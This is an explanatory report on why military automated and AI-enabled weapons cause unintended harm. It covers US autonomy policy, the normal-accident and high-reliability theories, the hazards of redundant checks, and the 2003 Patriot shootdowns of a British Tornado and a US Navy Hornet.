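# Military AI and autonomous systems: why unintended outcomes occur despite training and precautions

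## What counts as an unintended outcome, and what is meant to prevent it?

In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the two men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and a trained crew accepted the classification and fired.

The loss of the Tornado was an unintended outcome, meaning a result of military action that its commanders neither wanted nor ordered. Such outcomes have always been part of war, but over the past half-century armed forces have given machines more and more of the work of detecting, identifying and attacking targets. Many of the mistakes now involve a machine.

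Unintended outcomes come in four kinds. The first is mistaken harm to civilians, as when a crew takes an airliner for a fighter or a planner takes a school for a barracks. Friendly fire, which military reports also call fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Accidents wreck equipment or injure crews without anyone intending an attack, as when an unmanned boat rams another vessel in an exercise. The fourth kind, usually called inadvertent escalation, is the hardest to foresee. It occurs when one side's actions widen a conflict and that side did not expect them to, and a false warning of attack can start it as easily as a real shot. One event can belong to more than one kind, since the downing of an airliner may also bring two states closer to war.

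American officials use a narrower term, "unintended engagements", which leaves out collisions and most escalation because an engagement is a use of a weapon. Their list of causes goes beyond faults in the machine. According to a 2012 summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it includes human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

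Unintended outcomes, as meant here, exclude deliberate wrongdoing and accepted collateral damage. A commander who orders an attack on people they know to be civilians gets the result they wanted. Collateral damage is accepted when a commander attacks a military target expecting to kill civilians, which the law of war allows if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the staff estimate that three bystanders will die, the commander accepts this and three die, nobody has made an error in this sense, whether or not the decision was right. If the staff estimated no deaths and the strike kills a family asleep in the building, somebody has made an error. Harm caused by carelessness also counts as unintended, because an officer who approves a target list without reading it did not want to hit the wrong house. Outsiders often find it hard to tell these cases apart,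 because they seldom see the estimate and an army may have reasons to call a strike a mistake when it was not one.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

An automated machine performs a set task as its designers specified. Autonomy means that the machine chooses its own actions based on sensor data, without waiting for a person. Artificial intelligence is a family of techniques, today mostly machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer.

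The three do not always occur together. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since around 1980, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but its original design contained no machine learning. A language model that drafts a plan for a headquarters uses very recent AI but does not fire weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, US policy classifies weapons mainly by what the human operator does in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

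An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the US military's wording, but states have never agreed on one for international use. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of a shared meaning a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons.

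Three groups of systems matter for unintended outcomes. Automated defences such as Patriot and Phalanx protect a place or a ship against attacks that arrive too fast for people to handle alone. Autonomous vehicles and weapons include drones, boats and ground vehicles that steer themselves, and munitions that circle over an area until they detect something to strike. Decision-support software gathers data and proposes targets or plans for a person to approve, but does not itself attack. Maven, which the company Palantir supplies, is the best-known American example. It analyses intelligence data and evaluates possible targets. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing the New Yorker, reported that going from identifying a target in Maven to destroying it takes four clicks.

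Three terms describe a person's role in an attack. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each action. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and launches a "fire and forget" missile at it is in the loop, although the missile steers itself after launch. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts unless a person stops it. This is how Phalanx works in its automatic mode, where the gun engages whatever meets its criteria and a sailor can order it to stop. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody is in a position to approve or stop the attack.

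A person on the loop can intervene only if there is enough time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar five kilometres away arrives in about 17 seconds, during which a sailor has to notice it, understand the situation and act. Engineers call this tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. A person in the loop must give approval, but may have little to go on except the machine's own output. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself automation bias.

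### The ordinary precautions

Armed forces take precautions at several stages, beginning with design and testing, years before any crew sees the equipment. Engineers build in limits, such as sectors into which a gun cannot fire, and testers then try the system on ranges and in simulation. This stage should catch faulty parts, faulty code and misleading displays. However, tests can cover only a sample of wartime conditions. This limitation matters more for machine-learning systems because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a classifier that learned to recognize tanks from clear desert photographs may do badly with muddy tanks under trees.

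Legal review comes next. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. At this stage, lawyers judge the weapon rather than any particular strike, and they should catch a weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military target or one that needs restrictions on its use.

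Once the weapon has a crew, training teaches the operators what the system does and where it is unreliable. Certification, usually a graded exercise, keeps them from operating it until they have shown that they can. Together, training and certification are meant to prevent slips, misread displays and misplaced trust in the system.

Once the unit deploys, it follows rules of engagement, which state when and against what a force may fire. US air defenders, for example, work under one of three settings. Under "weapons free" they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. These rules are meant to prevent shots that a crew could take but that the situation does not justify. The self-defence exception matters a good deal with automated systems,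 because it can apply as soon as a computer reports a missile heading for the battery.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system in which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. It is meant to catch the most common confusion in air defence, which is between friendly and enemy aircraft. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because airliners carry no military codes and a friendly jet may have a broken transponder or yesterday's codes.

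Targets on the ground don't answer radio queries, so the corresponding safeguard is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. An analyst should check whether the building is the one in the report and whether it still serves its recorded purpose. After vetting, a commander must approve the strike, usually with a lawyer's advice, an estimate of civilian harm and a list of protected sites such as hospitals. Approval should prevent strikes on genuine targets that aren't worth the harm, and strikes that conflict with other operations. A crew defending itself against a missile may have no time to seek approval.

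The last precaution is a review after the strike, which can only help prevent errors in later strikes. Investigators compare what the weapon hit with what the planners meant it to hit, and look for the reason for any difference. A good review catches an error that would otherwise recur, but somebody first has to notice the error, which is less certain when no friendly forces were near enough to see the result.

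Seven of these eight precautions come before the shot, but their error rates can't simply be multiplied together. If each let through one error in ten and failed independently of the others, only one error in ten million would reach a target. In practice, the precautions address different errors. IFF can't catch a misidentified building, for example, and vetting doesn't help with an unknown jet two minutes away. The precautions also share inputs, so they are open to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same wrong database entry, all three can miss the error. A commentator quoted by Small Wars Journal blames an outdated database for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Safeguards can also interfere with one another because of interactive complexity, meaning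 that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. The evidence is uneven on which precautions work well enough to justify the trust that armies place in them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out several of these precautions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version replaced the original, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that it does not ban them, contrary to a number of news reports.

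The directive's central condition is that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. Judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not require manual control. On this reading, a commander could send an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a defined time and satisfy the directive without seeing the target. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but the directive does not require this.

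ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The wording is flexible because it has to cover both planned bombings, which can wait for human approval, and guns that defend ships against missiles, which cannot. But that flexibility also leaves inspectors with very little to measure.

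The testing rules require developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get instructions from the operator. If the way the system operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand.

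Covered systems must pass a senior review in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a system before formal development begins. The system needs approval again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver.

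Some categories of weapon are exempt from senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. Phalanx belongs to the second category, as do many of the automated weapons that have been in service longest. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the department had not required any weapon to go through senior review, and these exemptions may help explain why. Exempt weapons are still subject to the rules on testing and human judgment.

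A larger gap is the directive's scope, which excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines and any system that is not a weapon. It covers a missile that strikes a building but not the software that proposed the building as a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. A House version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee approved its own provisions on autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July 2026.

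### Where the directive stands now

The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the congressional primer of March 2026. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version within 90 days. It also ordered annual reviews to keep up with the capabilities of AI, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the department would limit the risk if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgment.

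The 90 days ran out in early September. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua drawing on the Washington Post, 谭 (2026) reported that the government had published no new version by late September. The dispatch also reported that American and Russian diplomats at UN talks in Geneva that month pushed to delete clauses that would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review AI-selected targets before a strike. Several of the deleted clauses resembled parts of the directive. This may hint at how the directive will be rewritten, though governments often keep domestic requirements that they refuse to accept in international agreements.

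As of early December 2026, the January 2023 text was the latest publicly known version. The department could have finished a new one without publishing it, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress of any change, and explain the reasons, within 30 days.

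## Why might accidents happen even when everyone follows procedure?

Unforeseen interactions and shared mistakes also carry errors past ordinary precautions in civilian industry. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied power stations, chemical plants, ships and aircraft, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people do their jobs. He called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is part of the system's design, not because they are frequent. Dismissing the operator and replacing the broken valve therefore do not remove that possibility.

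### Perrow's argument

Perrow built the theory on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Paul Scharre (2016) retells the accident for military readers in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaking seal in the cooling system got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipework closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered its position light. The reactor shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open. The valve's indicator light also failed.

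All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Some of what they did in the meantime made the accident worse. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, count Three Mile Island among the accidents that happened because operators followed the instructions they had learned in training.

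Perrow's first ingredient is interactive complexity. No single fault at the plant was serious, and the parts that affected one another did not belong to the same sequence of operations. Designers can check each part, and perhaps each pair of parts, but there are soon too many combinations to check. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, any of which might interact through a shared pipe, power supply or room. Sometimes an accident happens even though every part works as designed. Dulac and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash.

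Interactive complexity alone produces surprises, but people can often contain them if they have time to stop, investigate and find a substitute for whatever has failed. Tight coupling removes that time, so the first fault sets off several others before the operators understand it.

The remedies for the two properties conflict. When a system behaves in ways its designers did not foresee, the people closest to the problem need the freedom to investigate and depart from the manual. When a fault spreads in seconds, they need to carry out drilled responses immediately and without question. Perrow thought that no organization could do both at the same time. A missile defence crew faces this conflict whenever a track appears, because it must react within seconds and also doubt a display that may be wrong. Extra safety devices do not resolve the conflict, because each adds a part that can interact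 with the rest of the system. Perrow therefore proposed weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and abandoning the worst systems.

### The aircraft carrier as a counterexample

Researchers in California looked for organizations that seemed to contradict this prediction. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on flight operations aboard US aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost all leave within forty months.

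One task the researchers followed was setting the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing jet. Sailors must set each of four engines for the weight of the incoming aircraft. A wrong setting can tear off the jet's hook or let the jet roll over the edge of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings, ready to react if anything sounds wrong. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million.

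These researchers and others developed what became high reliability organizations theory from carriers, air traffic control and the electricity grid. It holds that an organization can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if it meets roughly four conditions. Its leaders give safety the same priority as performance, and everyone agrees on this. It learns constantly, from near misses and simulations as well as from accidents. It duplicates equipment and has people check one another's work. It also combines a clear chain of command with local authority, which is their direct answer to Perrow. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and is not penalized for being wrong. Because the crew changes so fast, training continues even on deployment.

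Scharre reports that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these losses, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of controls on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that the model would transfer to autonomous weapons in general, since neither the rest of the US military nor other countries' submarine fleets have matched it.

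Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, deny that aircraft carriers are the kind of system Perrow wrote about. Carriers are loosely coupled in peacetime, when the researchers were aboard, because they can delay or divert their jets. The researchers also described crews who knew almost everything technical about their work, which nobody can do in an interactively complex system. The engineers also object to how one researcher defined a highly reliable organization, as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Almost any organization still in business would pass that test. They consider accident rates a better measure, and the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

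The deckhand's authority is also hard to copy in air defence. A deckhand can only order a stop, which is nearly always safe on a carrier because the jet can go round again. A missile crew that holds its fire may spare an airliner or lose its ship. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. Even in peacetime, the safety margin could be thin. When the navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

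### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, chose to study the US nuclear arsenal because the theories disagreed about it. Perrow's theory predicts accidents in a system that complex and tightly coupled, while the rival theory predicts a good record because the people running it had money, discipline, backups and every reason to be careful. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found close calls that the public had never heard of.

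In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber in the air there as a safeguard, so that if headquarters lost contact with the base's early-warning radar, it could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If the burning aircraft had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost the radar and its backup at the same time. From a distance, that would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

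Sagan's view was closer to Perrow's. His conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, lists three reasons for accidents: backups introduce hidden common failures, tight coupling spreads them, and people protect their own units, which limits what the organization learns from a near miss. He thought the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected, and he did not accuse it of incompetence.

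Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who criticized the carrier research, reads the record more favourably. In Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, she notes that the false alarms of the past half-century led to no loss, and gives most of the credit to very conservative engineering. The dispute is partly about how to interpret near misses. When officers recognize a false warning in time, the incident can be counted as a safeguard that worked or as a catastrophe that nearly happened. Sagan's strongest cases are those in which a safeguard created the danger, as at Thule, because they are harder to count as successes for the system, but his cases do not establish how often this happens.

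### When more checks make things worse

Suppose three people check every proposed target, each against separate evidence, and each misses 5% of errors. Only 1 in 8,000 errors (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) would get past all three. If all three instead rely on one database, like the analyst, lawyer and commander described earlier, they can let through every error it contains.

Real cases lie in between, but even a few errors from a shared source can make up most of those that get through. If 1 error in 100 comes from the common database, and the checks are otherwise independent, the share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1 in 99. That is some 80 times the share in the first calculation. A fourth checker who uses the same database lowers it only to about 1 in 100. A checker with another source, such as a recent photograph of the building, could lower it far more.

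This is common-cause failure, and the shared factor doesn't have to be information. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three plugs they had just installed. A safeguard can also cause harm directly. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

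Sagan's 2004 paper on guards at nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, described two more ways redundancy can make a system less safe, both involving human behavior. People may take less care when they know that others are also checking, which he called social shirking. They may also take bigger risks because they feel protected, which he called overcompensation. Dulac and colleagues see overcompensation in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because the joints had a second sealing ring. The first ring failed, which led the second to fail as well.

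Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of an extra checker. If one careful checker misses 5% of errors, two independent checkers do worse only if each misses more than about 22%, since 0.22 squared is roughly 0.05. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and its results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause error. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about numbers but does not prove that more guards bring no benefit, a point Sagan had conceded. An army reviewing targets should therefore find out where each reviewer's information comes from before considering how many reviewers there are.

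### What a person in the loop can and cannot do

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, extended the pessimistic view to new technology in general. His report *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that armed forces should expect accidents, emergent effects and sabotage when they introduce technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Emergent effects are behaviours that nobody designed and that arise from the interaction of parts. Danzig argues that superior weapons may deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Other countries will copy the technology, often with lower safety standards, so the number of risky interactions will grow.

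He considers a human in the loop "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, gives the main reason. Missile defenders see only what radars and computers show them of the enemy missile, so the officer who approves the shot is not an independent check on the machine. In the arithmetic above, that officer is one more checker with the same database. If the software mistakes construction workers with pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, the officer sees insurgents too.

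Scharre is more hopeful because he gives the person a different job, which is to stop a weapon that is failing. He calls the damage the weapon can do before then its damage potential. This depends on what the weapon can hit and how hard, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long a person needs to intervene. If a gun engages a target every 20 seconds and its operator takes three minutes to notice a problem and shut it off, it can attack nine wrong targets.

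He compares weapons that attack enemy radars and might all use the same sensor and software. The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. If its software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, it can hit only what lies in its narrow field of view, and the crew can decline to fire another. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area for any radar. The same fault is therefore more likely to make it hit a friendly radar, although each Harpy can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval could keep attacking until it ran out of them. If a person had to approve each target, one mistaken strike would not automatically lead to another.

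Even if an operator misses the first error, as Danzig expects, they may still prevent the fifth. To do so, they must learn of the first error in time, and from a source other than the faulty display. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

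Using many copies of the same weapon makes the problem worse. Scharre points out that identical weapons share identical flaws, while thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Soldiers who all work from one faulty database may come closer to this than he allows. A small risk also becomes a near certainty over enough encounters. If a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly unit once in 10,000 encounters, a campaign with two million encounters would produce about 200 such attacks.

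### What war adds

Unlike a nuclear plant, a military system has an enemy that looks for the conditions in which it fails and then creates them, by hacking it, feeding it false signals or exploiting its predictable behavior. Machine-learning software gives the enemy many ways to do this. According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a targeting model can give confident wrong answers without warning when its inputs differ from its training data (distribution shift), and an enemy can also corrupt the training data.

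Armed forces get few chances to practise under real conditions. A carrier crew lands jets every day at sea, but an air defence unit may go years without facing a real attack, and Danzig notes that tests cannot reproduce what an enemy will think of. Secrecy also limits learning. Some of the close calls Sagan found had been in closed archives for decades, and two rivals will not share their software to test how it interacts.

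No one can pause a war to look for a fault. On 6 May 2010, the main US share index lost nearly 10% in minutes, at least partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading halts. Scharre uses the case to show that armies lack an outside authority that can stop both sides. Deaths also cannot be reversed the way trades can be cancelled. Safety devices can themselves get people killed, because a lock that prevents a mistaken launch may prevent a necessary one.

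### Could evidence refute the theory?

In its strongest form, Perrow's theory is nearly unfalsifiable. If accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time", a safe record can't disprove the theory, because an accident could still happen later. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find some complexity and tight coupling. The rival theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can say that an organization that had an accident was no longer highly reliable.

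A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a chance of up to about 3/*n* per trial, with 95% confidence. No aircraft was lost to a setting error in 250,000 landings on *Enterprise*, which rules out a loss rate much above 1 in 83,000 landings. There has been no accidental nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons, but if the yearly risk were constant, it could still be almost 4%.

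A narrower version of Perrow's theory can be tested. It predicts that, with equal use and equally good staff, more complex and tightly coupled systems have serious accidents more often, and that loosening the coupling reduces them. Researchers would have to rate each system's complexity and coupling before they knew its accident record. If the tightly coupled systems did no worse over many thousands of uses, that would count heavily against the theory. So would a finding that accidents nearly always result from one broken part or one ignored rule. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) proposes a rival explanation that puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software.

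Dulac and colleagues think that Perrow identified the right dangers but was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, duplication. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or build in delays. Some precautions work even against unforeseen faults, just as ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can foresee every cause of sinking. For a weapon, the equivalents might be a small magazine, a short flight time or a pause after each shot. Each limits the harm a fault can do, but also reduces the speed or reach that the army bought the weapon for.

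## Why did trained Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, John Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the campaign. Nine stopped Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. Patriot fits Perrow's description of a complex, tightly coupled system fairly well, but the inquiries also found ordinary failings that the army could have fixed, such as missing radios and narrow training.

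### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin where soldiers watch the radar picture. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a track, shown on the screen as a moving symbol. The computer classifies the track from its flight profile and other features, including whether it answers an IFF query. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. Each battery reports to a battalion command post, which coordinates several batteries and links them to higher headquarters.

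In semi-automatic mode, the crew is "in the loop" and must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the crew is "on the loop," and the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, as Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's decisions. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, although scientists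 soon disputed how well Patriot had worked.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. It gives a time only for the end of the flight, but the order of events is clear.

Ground crew checked the jet's IFF before the engines started and found it working. They tested only Mode 4, the encrypted mode, as the procedures then required. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any queries during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, and they were in the right positions.

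Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the pilot began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base, on a path that matched the profile Patriot's software associated with an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. A Mode 4 query got no reply. The crew could not fall back on Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because their equipment did not have the codes. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. At 23:48 GMT (02:48 in Kuwait), the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

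The battery also lacked information. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The poor links may explain the missing Mode 1 codes. They also kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognize a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

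The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its rules of engagement let it fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. The crew followed those rules, under which the computer's classification was enough to permit the shot. The board judged the rules too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. It also criticized the classification criteria, which engineers had made broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower. The crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats, not how to spot a false alarm.

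US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British view fits the evidence better. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but narrower criteria, Mode 1 codes, a data link or a flight route that took account of the batteries' positions might have done so too. The aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return.

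Scott McCarthy's 2013 thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, supervised by Nancy Leveson, compares the actions of the two crews. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they couldn't use it because they didn't know their IFF had failed. The soldiers on the ground had only the lack of an IFF reply to go on, which the software treated as a sign of a missile.

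Hawley's 2007 report puts the time available at less than 10 seconds, while the board put it at one minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the board's probably deserves more weight because its members had the soldiers' statements and the jet's data recorder. Even a minute left little time to consult headquarters through another battery's radio.

### The F-16 and the Hornet

Two days later a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. The crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and its radar targeted the jet as an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The pilot believed that an Iraqi missile site had locked on to him.

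After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units chose, as a precaution, to put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Hornets were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported one of them to the battalion command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post designated it as one. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also detected an apparent missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

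The officer directing the battle at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries prepared. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles launched, killing the Hornet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

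This is close to a textbook case of interactive complexity. The standby rule and the automatic mode each did what users expected, but together they turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. But Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to an online repost of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and Central Command decided against any discipline.

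It is still unclear what the radars detected. The published summary of Central Command's findings describes a jet that operators mistook for a missile. Hawley believes that the reported track matched no real object and that electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment produced it. On his account, the interceptor flew towards an empty point, switched on its own seeker and found the Hornet nearby. Theodore Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggested that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same mode could create such "ghost" missiles. If either man is right, the batteries agreed because of a common-cause failure, and their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than the operators thought.

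Soldiers had seen Patriot display false missiles before. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an incident witnessed by Robert Riggs's Texas television crew, which had been placed with the battalion before the invasion. The crew was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when the symbol of an incoming missile appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but an internal army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

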